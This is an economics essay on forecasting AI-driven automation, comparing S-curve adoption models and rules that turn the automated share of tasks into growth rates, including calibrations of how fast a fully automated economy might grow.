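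The spread of hybrid corn in the United States shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an S-curve. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid corn in different states and farming districts, and summarised each by its starting date, slope and ceiling. He explained the slopes and ceilings by how profitable the new seed was for farmers, assuming that it raised yields by a roughly constant 10–15%. *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, by Meyers and Rhode, reviews the long debate that followed.

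Other researchers explained the same spread differently. Ryan and Gross found that farmers in Iowa were influenced by their peers, and the sociologist Everett Rogers objected that Griliches had left out this kind of learning. Richard Sutch emphasised the drought of 1936 and promotion by the US Department of Agriculture. Hybrid seed also became cheaper relative to ordinary seed, falling from about 3.5 times the price in the late 1930s to 1.8 times by the mid-1950s. Paul David criticised Griliches for assuming the logistic curve instead of deriving it from an economic model. In a later account of this work, Griliches acknowledged that the curve treats time as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises with the passage of time alone.

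Detailed data can sometimes rule out contagion. Young proves that if a technology spreads by contagion, the pace of adoption divided by f(1 − f), where f is the share that has adopted, can't rise over time, even if people differ in how readily they adopt. With a cost threshold, the ratio can rise. If log difficulty is normally distributed, it rises by about half as f goes from 50% to 98%. But it falls before the midpoint, as it can under contagion, so this test would be of little use early in a transition.

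### What happens when costs or wages change

Suppose the share of tasks that are automated follows an S-curve, rising from 5% to 95% in 15 years, and machine costs halve every three years. If costs stop falling when machines do half of the tasks, the cost-threshold model predicts that automation stops at 50%, because the remaining tasks are still cheaper to do by hand. In the simple contagion model, automation continues to 100% because firms keep learning from each other.

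If labour costs jump by 20% when half of tasks are automated, more tasks immediately become worth automating in the threshold model, and the automated share rises from 50% to 58%. In the contagion model, the increase has no effect unless higher wages also make firms copy each other faster.

A temporary subsidy also has different effects in the two models. Suppose a government pays firms to automate early, which raises the share from 10% to 20%, and then withdraws the money. In the contagion model, the additional users persuade others, and the share reaches every later level about two years sooner. In the cost-threshold model, the next tasks are still too expensive to automate when the subsidy ends. Even if firms keep the subsidised machines, the share stays at 20% for about two years, until costs fall enough for firms to automate more tasks without a subsidy.

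Adoption probably involves both processes, since a firm has to know about a machine and find it worth buying. Forecasters can extend the current curve without knowing which process matters more, but they need to know this to predict how a tax, a chip shortage or a wage rise would change the curve.

### Separate curves for cognitive and physical tasks

A single S-curve assumes that tasks cluster around one level of difficulty. There may be two clusters, because AI currently handles cognitive work much better than physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds this difference into a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, often require far more computation than mathematics or logic.

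Bara's numerical example has one cognitive and one physical task. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ units of computation for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one. Machines take over a task once the world's yearly supply of computation is enough to replace all 10⁹ hours of human work in the example. The supply starts at 10²² units and grows by about 22% a year, so machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. If the physical task required infinite computation, people would do it forever and keep receiving half of all income.

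These dates depend heavily on the inputs. The 10⁹ hours equal the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a workforce 1,000 times as large would delay both dates by 35 years. With the original workforce but a supply of computation that doubled every year, the dates would come sooner, in about 3 and 27 years. The order of the two tasks is less sensitive to the inputs, because it depends only on physical work needing more computation.

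If many tasks are cognitive and many are physical, and machines take over the cognitive ones first, the automated share would follow two S-curves in succession. Suppose half of all tasks are cognitive and go from 5% to 95% automated between years 0 and 10, while the physical half does so between years 15 and 35. Machines then do 25% of all tasks in year 5, 48% in year 10, 52% in year 15 and 75% in year 25. An observer in year 13 could easily conclude that automation had reached its limit at about half of all tasks. Latham-Proença gets a single curve without this plateau by assuming that robots take over most physical work within the same 15 years.

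### Technical feasibility and adoption

Another refinement separates what AI can do from what firms use it for. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can technically automate by the fraction of those tasks that firms have actually automated. That fraction follows a logistic curve over time.

Chen estimates that AI will eventually be technically able to do between 40% and 80% of all tasks, based on studies of how exposed different jobs are to AI and other automation. Chen's adoption curve levels off at 80% of those tasks, because checking AI's work, legal liability and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems make some feasible automation unprofitable. At the midpoint of the range, 60%, AI ends up doing 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of all tasks.

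The automation share is the product of the two parts, so it rises later than either one. When both are halfway to their ceilings, AI does 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of tasks, which is a quarter of the eventual total. A breakthrough can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks AI could do but barely change the automation share at first.

However, Chen's adoption curve is very steep. If its speed setting of 2.0 is a yearly rate, adoption goes from 5% to 95% of its ceiling in about three years. By comparison, Meyers and Rhode describe hybrid seeds going from their first commercial success in the early 1930s to almost complete use in the mid-1950s. Chen designed the model as a stress test for the financial system, which may justify a fast scenario but makes the model less useful as a forecast. The adoption curve also depends only on time, so adoption would continue on schedule even if AI became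 more expensive.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

If the automation share f follows a logistic curve with ceiling M, its growth rate is r(1 − f/M), where r is the maximum rate. The ceiling hardly affects growth when f is small. At an automation share of 2%, growth is 98% of its maximum rate if the ceiling is 100%, and 96% if the ceiling is 50%. Since nobody knows r in advance either, a curve with the lower ceiling and a slightly higher r can fit the early data about as well.

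The table compares two such curves. Curve A has a ceiling of 100%, an r of 0.40 and a midpoint in year 10. Curve B has a ceiling of 50%, an r of 0.42 and a midpoint in year 7.85.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A (ceiling 100%) | 1.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 16.8% | 31.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Curve B (ceiling 50%) | 1.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 15.7% | 25.8% | 35.6% | 47.6% |

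For the first four years the curves are nearly identical, even though machines eventually do twice as many tasks on curve A as on curve B. In year 6 they differ by only about one percentage point, far less than survey wording can shift measures of AI use. The gap becomes clear only around year 8, when curve B has passed its midpoint and begun to slow down. Even then, the slowdown could be the pause between cognitive and physical automation rather than a sign that automation is nearing its ceiling.

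Latham-Proença accordingly says that current evidence can't distinguish between ceilings of 60%, 90% and 100%.

Even with a long series of data, an estimate of the curve's ceiling can be wrong. Griliches had figures on hybrid corn up to 1956, when the switch to hybrid seed was far advanced in much of the country. According to Meyers and Rhode, he chose each ceiling by eye, picking the value that made the data look like a straight line on logistic graph paper. Using later data, Dixon (1980) found in *Hybrid Corn Revisited* that use of hybrid seed had risen past Griliches's ceilings and reached nearly 100% almost everywhere.

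The shape of the curve may have contributed to this error. Young notes Dixon's finding that a Gompertz function fits the corn data better than a logistic one. A Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that rises fastest at 37% of its ceiling and then slows gradually. If it takes 15 years to go from 5% to 95%, it takes 5.4 years to reach 50% and another 9.6 to reach 95%. An analyst who expected a symmetric curve would mistake the point of fastest growth for the halfway mark and predict a ceiling of 74% for a technology that eventually reaches 100%.

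## Turning the automation share into a growth rate

An S-curve gives an automation share for every year, and a second rule turns each share into a growth rate. The task model has an exact formula for how fast capital grows at a given share. Latham-Proença replaces it with a simpler curve between two chosen growth rates. The formula and the curve can differ by several percentage points in the middle of the transition.

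### The production function

With Cobb-Douglas production, output is the geometric mean of the amounts done of all the tasks, and spreading machines and workers evenly over their tasks makes that mean as high as possible. If 200 machines work on two tasks, an even split gives a geometric mean of 100, while a split of 150 and 50 gives 87. In terms of capital, K, and effective labour, AL (the number of workers multiplied by their productivity), the result is the production function given earlier:

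Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

*Tasks at Work* (2026), a handbook chapter on task models, derives the same form, with an extra productivity factor in front, for an economy in which each task can be done only by machines or only by one group of workers. Automation changes the exponents because it moves tasks from people to machines. Improving the machine for a task that machines already do raises the productivity factor without changing the exponents.

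Aghion and colleagues point out that more automation raises output only if each machine task gets more capital than each human task gets effective labour, or K/f > AL/(1 − f). In the earlier example with 400 units of capital and 100 of effective labour, output rises with the automation share until f = 0.8, where it reaches 500. At f = 0.9 it would be only 482, because each machine task would get too little capital. Firms would keep people on the remaining tasks until they had built more machines.

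### How fast capital grows

Gross capital growth is investment divided by the capital stock, or sY/K. It is easiest to follow in terms of capital per effective worker, x = K/(AL). Dividing the production function by K gives

gross capital growth = s × e^E(f) × x^−(1 − f), where E(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f).

E(f) is called the entropy term because it has the same formula as entropy in information theory. It captures the benefit of dividing the tasks between machines and people, which lets each concentrate on fewer of them. The factor e^E(f) is 1 when machines do none or all of the tasks and peaks at 2 when they do half.

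The last factor, x^−(1 − f), represents diminishing returns, where 1 − f is the share of tasks left to people. As that share shrinks, returns to investment diminish more slowly.

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year and uses machines for 40% of its tasks. Effective labour grows by 2% a year, and x is 25.6. The entropy factor is then 1.96 and the diminishing-returns factor is 0.143, so each unit of capital produces 0.28 units of output a year. Investing 25% of that output adds 7% to the capital stock each year. After depreciation, capital grows by 2%, the same rate as effective labour, so the economy can continue like this indefinitely.

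Now suppose machines suddenly become able to do 70% of the tasks. The entropy factor falls slightly, to 1.84, but the diminishing-returns factor rises to 0.378, so each unit of capital produces 0.70 units of output. Gross capital growth rises to 17.4%, and net growth to 12.4%.

### Growth at a constant automation share

This faster growth can't last if the automation share then stays at 70%. Capital is growing by 12.4% a year and effective labour by 2%, so capital per effective worker rises and diminishing returns set in again. Capital growth keeps falling until it is back at 2%, and output growth falls with it.

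The same happens at any automation share below one. In the long run, capital must grow at the same rate as effective labour, or x would keep changing and push the growth rate up or down. So the automation share has no effect on long-run growth in this version of the model. This result is standard. Vernazza's *Convergence Dynamics in the Solow Growth Model* gives it for the textbook model of growth through investment, where output per person eventually grows at the rate of technological progress. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise notes that if all technological progress makes labour more productive and the saving rate is constant, capital and output grow as fast as effective labour.

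What the automation share does change is the level of output. Setting gross capital growth equal to g + δ, where g is the growth rate of effective labour, gives the long-run value of x:

x* = [s × e^E(f) / (g + δ)]^(1/(1 − f)).

In the example, a permanent rise in f from 0.4 to 0.5 eventually doubles output relative to its old path, and a rise to 0.7 increases it about 21-fold. More generally, when capital has diminishing returns, policies that promote growth raise the growth rate temporarily and the level of output permanently (Groth 2014, *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*).

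The transition takes longer when the automation share f is higher. The gap between the capital-to-output ratio and its long-run value shrinks at a rate of (1 − f)(g + δ) a year. With growth g at 2% and depreciation δ at 5%, the gap shrinks by 3.5% a year at f = 0.5 and halves in about 20 years. At f = 0.9, it shrinks by 0.7% a year and halves in about 99 years.

For comparison, Groth calculates a half-life of 13 years for a conventional economy in which the exponent on capital is one third and the population grows by 1% a year. Groth considers half-lives between about 8 and 35 years reasonable given the empirical studies. An economy with 90% of its tasks automated would adjust far more slowly than even an economy with a 35-year half-life.

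The table shows output growth after the automation share rises suddenly from 0.4 and then stays constant. It excludes the one-off jump in output on the day the share rises.

| New automation share | Half-life | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 33 years | 9.3% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
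| 0.9 | 99 years | 18.2% | 14.9% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

A higher automation share means a higher growth rate, as Latham-Proença writes in the Coefficient Giving blog post, but only while the economy is still adjusting. At high automation shares, the adjustment outlasts any period the calculator covers. If the share stopped rising at 90%, the economy would still be growing by more than 5% a year a century later, even though its long-run rate is 2%. If it stopped at 50%, most of the extra growth would be gone within a generation.

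### The log-linear mapping

Taking logarithms of the formula for gross capital growth gives

ln(gross capital growth) = ln s + E(f) − (1 − f) ln x.

If the entropy term and x were constant, the right-hand side would be a straight line in f, and equal steps in automation would multiply gross growth by equal factors. In fact both change during a transition. Latham-Proença uses a straight line anyway and makes it pass through two chosen points: today's growth rate, g₀, when the newly automated share u is zero, and the full-automation growth rate, g_full, when u is one. The result is the log-linear mapping:

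g + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1 − u) × (g_full + δ)^u.

With the central inputs, gross growth rises from 7% (2% net growth plus 5% depreciation) to 23% (18% plus 5%), an increase by a factor of 3.29. At the halfway point, it has risen by a factor of 1.81, the square root of 3.29, to 12.7%. Subtracting depreciation leaves net growth of 7.7%.

Each additional ten percentage points of automation multiplies gross growth by about 1.13, so the first ten points add 0.9 percentage points to growth and the last ten add 2.6. Applying this relationship to the S-curve for a 15-year transition gives the following growth path.

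| Year | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly automated share (u) | 0% | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| Growth rate | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 18.0% |

Growth lags behind automation. Halfway through the transition, machines do half of the tasks, but the growth rate has risen by only about a third of its eventual increase. Automation is fastest in year 7.5, while the growth rate rises fastest around year 9, by almost two percentage points a year.

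The mapping uses gross growth, which is investment divided by capital, because the task model determines that quantity. It doesn't require a value for the initial automation share, f₀, because observed growth already reflects the tasks machines do today.

If automation stops at a ceiling, f_max, putting that value in place of u gives the growth rate at the end of the transition:

g_end + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1 − f_max) × (g_full + δ)^f_max.

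A ceiling of 50% gives 7.7% growth, and one of 75% gives 12.1%. Latham-Proença says current evidence can't distinguish between ceilings of 60%, 90% and 100%, which give final growth rates of 9.3%, 15.4% and 18%. A 50% ceiling therefore brings just over a third of the increase in growth that a 100% ceiling would.

The calculator keeps growth at this final rate for the rest of its period, but in the task model growth would slow. If machines did 40% of all tasks at the start, a 50% ceiling would leave the automation share at 70%. People would still do the other 30% of tasks, and growth would gradually return to 2%. Latham-Proença acknowledges this and describes the final rate as applying to the modelled period rather than to the long run.

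### Testing the straight line

Latham-Proença calls the mapping an approximation that omits the entropy term and changes in capital per effective worker. The mapping also uses a formula for capital growth to describe output growth.

The earlier example shows how much the first two omissions matter. Growth is 2% at f = 0.4. At f = 1, each unit of capital produces one unit of output a year, so gross growth is 25% and net growth is 20%. At f = 0.7, halfway through the remaining tasks, the straight line between these endpoints gives 8.2%, while the task formula gives the 12.4% calculated above if x stays at 25.6.

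The entropy term accounts for all of this difference. It raises gross growth at the midpoint by about a third relative to the straight line, because dividing the work between machines and people helps most when both do a substantial part. The size of the error therefore depends on f₀, even though the mapping was meant to make f₀ unnecessary. If machines had done 60% of the tasks at the start, the task formula would give 10.6% at the midpoint, while the line would still give 8.2%.

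The exact figure falls as capital accumulates. During the transition, capital grows faster than effective labour, so x rises above 25.6. At f = 0.7, people still do 30% of the tasks, and their contribution grows more slowly than the number of machines. Each additional machine therefore adds less output, which leaves less to invest per unit of capital. A 10% increase in x lowers gross growth by about 3%, for example from 17.4% to 16.9%.

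The table compares the straight line with the task formula over a 15-year transition, first with x held constant and then with x rising as the economy invests.

| Capital growth in year | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Task formula, x constant | 2.0% | 6.4% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Task formula, x rising | 2.0% | 6.1% | 11.2% | 16.8% | 20.0% |

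Capital accumulation makes only a modest difference because 15 years is short. By year 7.5, capital per effective worker has risen by 27%, which reduces growth from 12.4% to 11.2%. Capital per effective worker would have to reach about 2.5 times its starting level for the formula to match the straight line. Much more capital would build up over a transition lasting several decades, and the straight line might then overstate growth in the middle.

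In this example, the log-linear mapping understates capital growth by about three percentage points at the midpoint of a fast transition. It is therefore a cautious approximation to this production function, but it could still overstate actual growth, because output would grow more slowly if tasks were harder to substitute for one another than Cobb-Douglas assumes.

### From capital growth to output growth

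Treating capital growth as output growth is harmless at the endpoints, where the two are equal. In between they can be far apart. Latham-Proença's technical note gives the exact relation:

output growth = f × capital growth + (1 − f) × effective labour growth + (yearly rise in f) × ln[(K/f) / (AL/(1 − f))].

The last term is the direct gain from moving tasks to machines. It contains the logarithm of the ratio of capital in each machine task to labour in each human task. In a Cobb-Douglas economy firms spend the same on every task, so this ratio is also how many times cheaper a task is by machine than by hand.

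In year 7.5 of the example, the first two terms add up to 8.4%. The automation share is rising by 6.6 percentage points a year, and tasks are about 14 times cheaper by machine. The last term is therefore 0.066 × ln 14, or about 17%, and output grows by about 26% a year. Over the whole transition, output rises about 20-fold, compared with fourfold for the straight line with the same endpoints.

These enormous gains depend on machines being far cheaper than people at every task they take over. That would make sense if a technical breakthrough, such as a new AI model or robot, suddenly let machines do tasks at low cost that they couldn't do before. Under the cost rule, by contrast, machines take over each task when they cost the same as people, so the last term would be zero.

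The jump in capital growth would disappear too. Capital grew faster at f = 0.7 because each unit of capital produced 0.70 units of output instead of 0.28. If automation doesn't immediately raise output, the ratio of output to capital stays the same and investment doesn't speed up. Growth would then have to come from machines improving at their tasks after the switch.

In *Tasks at Work*, the productivity gain from automating a small set of tasks depends on their share of the economy's spending and how much cheaper machines make them. Suppose firms automate tasks that account for 5% of spending. The economy gets about 0.5% more output from the same inputs if machines do these tasks 10% more cheaply, and 12% more if machines do them at a tenth of the cost. Automation with small savings, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", can displace many workers and still add little to productivity.

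The automation share measures how many tasks have moved to machines, but not how much each move saved, so two economies could follow the same S-curve and grow at very different rates. Latham-Proença's mapping avoids this problem by fixing the growth rates at both ends, which builds an assumption about cost savings into the path between them.

### Depreciation and the linear rule

In the mapping, the depreciation rate affects the shape of the curve but not its endpoints. With no depreciation, growth at the midpoint is the geometric mean of 2% and 18%, which is 6.0%. At a depreciation rate of 5% it is 7.7%, and at 10% it is 8.3%. Midpoint growth rises with depreciation only because the endpoints are fixed as net growth rates. The mapping adds the depreciation rate to both endpoints, so a higher rate brings them closer together in proportional terms, which straightens the curve.

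With an extremely high depreciation rate, the mapping would approach a linear rule, in which each additional percentage point of automation adds the same amount to growth:

g = (1 − u) × g₀ + u × g_full.

This gives 10% at the midpoint. The table shows what each choice implies for the leading economies over a 15-year transition with a ceiling of 100%.

| Rule | Growth at the midpoint | Average growth | Income after 15 years (start = 1) |
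|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear, no depreciation | 6.0% | 7.9% | 3.3 |
| Log-linear, 5% depreciation | 7.7% | 8.8% | 3.7 |
| Log-linear, 10% depreciation | 8.3% | 9.1% | 3.9 |
| Linear | 10.0% | 10.0% | 4.5 |

The choice matters because Latham-Proença takes the 18% from a model by Korinek and Suh that assumes 10% depreciation, while the calculator uses 5%. Using 10% throughout would raise final income by about 5%, and switching to the linear rule would raise it by about 20%. Both changes are small compared with the gap between any of these outcomes and the final income of 1.35 that steady 2% growth would give.

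### The hyperbolic rule

In the version of Zeira's model by Aghion and colleagues, described earlier, a higher automation share does raise long-run growth. With the automation share written as f, their formula is

g = z / (1 − f),

where z is the growth rate of overall (total factor) productivity and the number of workers is constant.

The formula comes from a feedback loop. When productivity grows at rate z, output grows too, and some of the extra output becomes new capital. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Because capital's exponent is f, it contributes f × g to growth, so g = z + fg, which rearranges to g = z/(1 − f). With more automation, each round of investment produces more output to invest in the next.

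This seems to contradict the finding that long-run growth is the same at every automation share. The difference lies in what improves. Suppose workers become more productive at a rate a in the tasks they do, and machines at a rate m in theirs. *Tasks at Work* shows that in a Cobb-Douglas economy both kinds of progress act through the same overall productivity factor, weighted by the share of tasks they affect:

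z = f × m + (1 − f) × a.

Putting this into the hyperbolic rule gives g = a + m × f/(1 − f). If machines don't improve at their existing tasks, m is zero and growth equals a, whatever the automation share. This is the case in Latham-Proença's production function, where a unit of capital always does the same amount of work. If people improve by 2% a year (a) and machines by 1% (m), long-run growth is 2.7% at f = 0.4, 4.3% at f = 0.7 and 11% at f = 0.9.

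Keeping z constant as automation proceeds is therefore a strong assumption, because moving tasks from people to machines leaves z unchanged only if machines improve as fast as people do. Trammell and Korinek suggest that most past progress may instead have raised the productivity of labour. Capital accumulates and labour doesn't, so labour is the scarcer input, and inventions that make it more productive tend to be more profitable. Progress of this kind would help explain the stable long-run growth that the simple hyperbolic rule fails to fit.

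If z is constant, the hyperbolic rule is directly comparable with the others. Growth starts at g₀, and 1 − f shrinks in proportion to the tasks that people still do, so the rule becomes g = g₀/(1 − u).

| Newly automated share (u) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 16.4% | 18.0% |
| Log-linear | 2.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 18.0% |
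| Hyperbolic | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | no limit |

On the hyperbolic curve, automating the first half of the remaining tasks only doubles growth. The curve overtakes the log-linear one at about 86%, and near full automation it rises without limit. The last few tasks matter most because only they still hold back capital accumulation. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this steepness with an economy in which machines can do all the work but land still earns 5% of income. Raising capital's share of income from 33% to 95% increases long-run growth more than tenfold.

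The hyperbolic rule predicts much less growth than Latham-Proença's log-linear curve when automation stops well short of complete, but its predictions are much more sensitive to the exact ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 75% to 90% of tasks would raise growth from 8% to 20% under the hyperbolic rule, compared with 12.1% to 15.4% on the log-linear curve.

However, the hyperbolic rule gives long-run growth rates, which an economy approaches slowly. The economy in the earlier example starts at f = 0.4 with 2% growth, which implies a z of 1.2%. At f = 0.9, its long-run growth rate is 12%. If firms automate the additional tasks at equal cost, so that output doesn't jump, growth rises to only 3% at first and reaches about 4% after 15 years. After a century, it is still below 9%.

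## How fast a fully automated economy would grow

The log-linear mapping requires a growth rate for an economy in which machines do every task, and Latham-Proença sets it at 18% a year and tests rates from 10% to 30%. Final income in the leading economies would be 2.3 times its starting level at 10%, 3.7 times at 18% and 7.2 times at 30%.

### Growth in an AK economy

When machines do every task, total output is Y = qK, where q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital. With an investment share s and a depreciation rate δ, capital and output both grow at

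g_full = s × q − δ.

Suppose machines worth 100 produce 50 a year. If the economy invests 56% of this output, it builds new machines worth 28. Old machines worth 10 wear out, so the stock grows to 118. The next year the machines produce 59, and if the investment and depreciation rates stay the same, the economy grows by another 18%.

The inverse of q is the ratio of capital to output. At q = 0.5, an economy needs two dollars of machines to produce one dollar of output a year. Different combinations of the three inputs can lead to the same growth rate, as the first two rows of the table show.

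| Investment share (s) | Output per unit of capital (q) | Depreciation (δ) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.50 | 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.92 | 5% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 5% | 3.3% |

The last row uses the capital-to-output ratio from the first section's example, in which capital worth 300 produced 100 a year. If that economy kept investing a quarter of its output and its machines became no more productive, full automation would add little to its growth.

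Latham-Proença has no credible estimate of q for a fully automated economy. Such an estimate would have to cover robots, data centres, power systems, mines and factories, and the machinery that makes them. Latham-Proença therefore takes the 18% directly from Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

### Where the 18% comes from

Korinek and Suh don't fix the investment share in advance. Their households choose how much to consume and how much to invest, and in a fully automated economy this leads to a long-run growth rate of

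g = (q − ρ − δ) / η.

A household that gives up one unit of consumption to buy a machine receives q a year, minus depreciation. The numerator is the amount by which this return exceeds the discount rate, ρ, which is the return the household needs just to make up for its impatience. The parameter η measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and rises. At η = 2, they choose one percentage point of consumption growth for every two points of return above ρ.

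With q = 0.50, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.10 and η = 2, growth is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, or 18% a year. The AK formula gives an investment share of (0.18 + 0.10)/0.50, or 56%.

The table shows what happens if one parameter changes and the others stay the same.

| Parameter changed | Growth rate | Investment share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 56% |
| η = 1 | 36% | 92% |
| η = 3 | 12% | 44% |
| q = 0.4 | 13% | 58% |
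| q = 0.3 | 8% | 60% |
| δ = 5% | 20.5% | 51% |

Korinek and Suh call these parameter values standard in the literature. Economists developed them for economies that depend on human labour, and nobody has observed how productive machines would be, or how much people would save, in an economy that doesn't. The 18% is therefore a calibration, the result of putting conventional values into a model. Latham-Proença calls it a published benchmark, not an empirical estimate or a precise forecast.

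The calibration also assumes, less obviously, that households invest a much larger share of output once the economy is fully automated. Replacing worn-out capital takes about 22% of output at the start of the simulations, while households in the fully automated economy invest 56%. Output per unit of capital changes far less. The starting economy produces about 2.14 units of output a year from 4.6 units of capital and one unit of labour, or 0.46 per unit of capital, and full automation raises this only to 0.50.

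Households invest so much because automation raises the return on one more machine. At the start, capital receives about 34% of income, so one more machine earns 0.34 × 0.46, or 16% a year, which leaves 6% after depreciation. After full automation, capital receives nearly all income, and one more machine earns 50%, or 40% after depreciation. If households ignored the higher return and invested only 23% of output, the economy would grow by 0.23 × 0.50 − 0.10, or 1.5% a year.

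### How saving responds

A more recent model, in Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026), gives a similarly wide range for two economies with the same path of technology. Growth reaches 11.7% a year by 2045 if households choose their saving optimally, but only 2.2% if saving stays at 23% of GDP, according to El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026).

Saving rises mainly because a growing share of income comes from machines. According to El Financiero, households in the model reinvest about the same fraction of their capital income as they do now, but as capital income's share of the total grows, saving eventually has to exceed 50% of GDP. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and its owners reinvest 55% of that, while workers' saving adds another 1% of GDP. Total saving is then 23% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 95% and its owners still reinvest 55%, they alone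 save 52% of GDP.

Households still have to postpone much of their consumption, and they do so only if interest rates are high. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the ten-year real interest rate in the model jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when the automation shock hits. Short-term rates don't move at first, because the news doesn't change how many machines exist today. Thirty-year rates rise by 14 to 28 percentage points.

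Bond markets showed nothing like this in October 2026. The ten-year real yield on US government debt was about 2.75%, up 0.85 points since the end of 2025. Between March and October, two-year real yields rose by 1.57 points and thirty-year yields by only 0.42 points, whereas the model predicts that long-term rates would rise most. In El Financiero's summary of Fernández-Villaverde's view, anyone who believes in transformative AI disagrees with the bond market. Investors may be wrong, and we can't tell from the yields whether they doubt that automation will happen or doubt that it will need so much saving.

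Current spending on AI is also small compared with the investment assumed in these economic models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest about $780 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP, up from 1.3% in 2025. Raising national saving from 23% to 50% of GDP would free up more than ten times as much.

Automation could also reduce saving, because workers who lose their wages can no longer save from them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites 2012 work by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which this loss weakens later investment. It uses the term "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines generates enough saving to maintain and extend automation. In the simple AK formula, capital grows only if s × q exceeds δ. With q = 0.5 and 10% depreciation, the owners of machines would have to reinvest more than 20% of their income.

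Ownership therefore matters for growth as well as for inequality. If governments taxed machine income heavily to support people without wages, and the recipients spent all the money, the investment share could fall well below 56%. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that households living hand to mouth would suffer a loss equivalent to between two fifths and two thirds of their consumption, and that keeping their consumption on trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP. If the full fifth came out of investment, an economy with q = 0.5 and 10% depreciation would grow by 8% instead of 18%. If machine owners consumed less instead, growth would stay at 18%.

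### Hanson's growth equation

The jump from 4.3% to 45% growth in Hanson's simplest 2001 model comes from a different mechanism. The model's inputs are human labour, computers and all other capital, with exponents α, γ and β. In steady growth,

growth = (technology growth + α × population growth + γ × computer price decline) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.50 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before machine intelligence, growth is therefore

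(0.010 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3%.

Once computers can replace people in general, the exponent on human labour moves to computers. α falls to zero, γ rises to 0.27, and growth becomes

(0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45%.

A fully automated economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some customers insist on being served by people, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, growth slows to 31% a year, but the economy still doubles every 27 months.

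Unlike the 18% in an AK economy, the 45% depends mainly on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of only 4.3%, even with machine intelligence. If the price halved every ten years, it would give 12.5%. If the price fell about 13% a year, the rate given earlier for lithium batteries, it would give 21%. For work that needs robots, battery prices may be a better guide than computer prices.

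Hanson's economy needs this technological progress because the three exponents add up to 0.77. Doubling the number of workers and machines therefore raises output by only 71%, as if land or some other input stayed fixed. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth and lowers technology growth to keep the initial growth rate about the same, the economy's doubling time after machine intelligence arrives falls from 18 months to less than six.

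### Construction time

Hanson also assumes that machines never wear out and that firms can build them instantly. In reality, a power station or chip factory takes years to build, and this delay slows growth most when growth is fast. The machines completed this year were paid for out of the smaller output of an earlier year. If construction takes τ years, the AK formula becomes

g + δ = s × q × e^(−gτ).

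With Korinek and Suh's values for depreciation, investment and output per unit of capital, a construction time of one year reduces growth from 18% to 14.3%, two years to 12.0%, and five years to 8.4%. Robots might build factories faster than people do, but even a delay of a few months would matter at a growth rate of 45%.

### Land, energy and minerals

A fully automated economy can still depend on inputs that nobody can produce more of. Korinek and Suh distinguish these fixed factors, such as land, minerals and solar radiation, from capital, which includes robots, power plants and chip factories. They expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be scarce in the short term, but firms can build more of both. Chips also contain some raw materials whose supply is fixed, such as certain rare earths, and in the very long run energy may be the scarcest input.

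In their extended model, a fixed factor M receives a constant share of income, 1 − α. Once machines can do all the work, output is

Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1 − α),

where A is the level of technology. Each additional machine now has less land or fewer minerals to work with, so returns diminish again. Households stop adding capital when the yearly return on another machine falls to ρ + δ, which is 14% with the values above. Growth then ends unless technology improves.

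Capital may have to grow enormously before it reaches that point. Suppose output per unit of capital is 0.5 when automation becomes complete, and the fixed factor receives 10% of income, the share Korinek and Suh use in their simulation. An additional machine initially returns 45% a year, and the capital stock has to grow about 118,000-fold before the return drops to 14%. If the fixed factor receives 30% of income instead, the return starts at 35% and capital has to grow only 21-fold.

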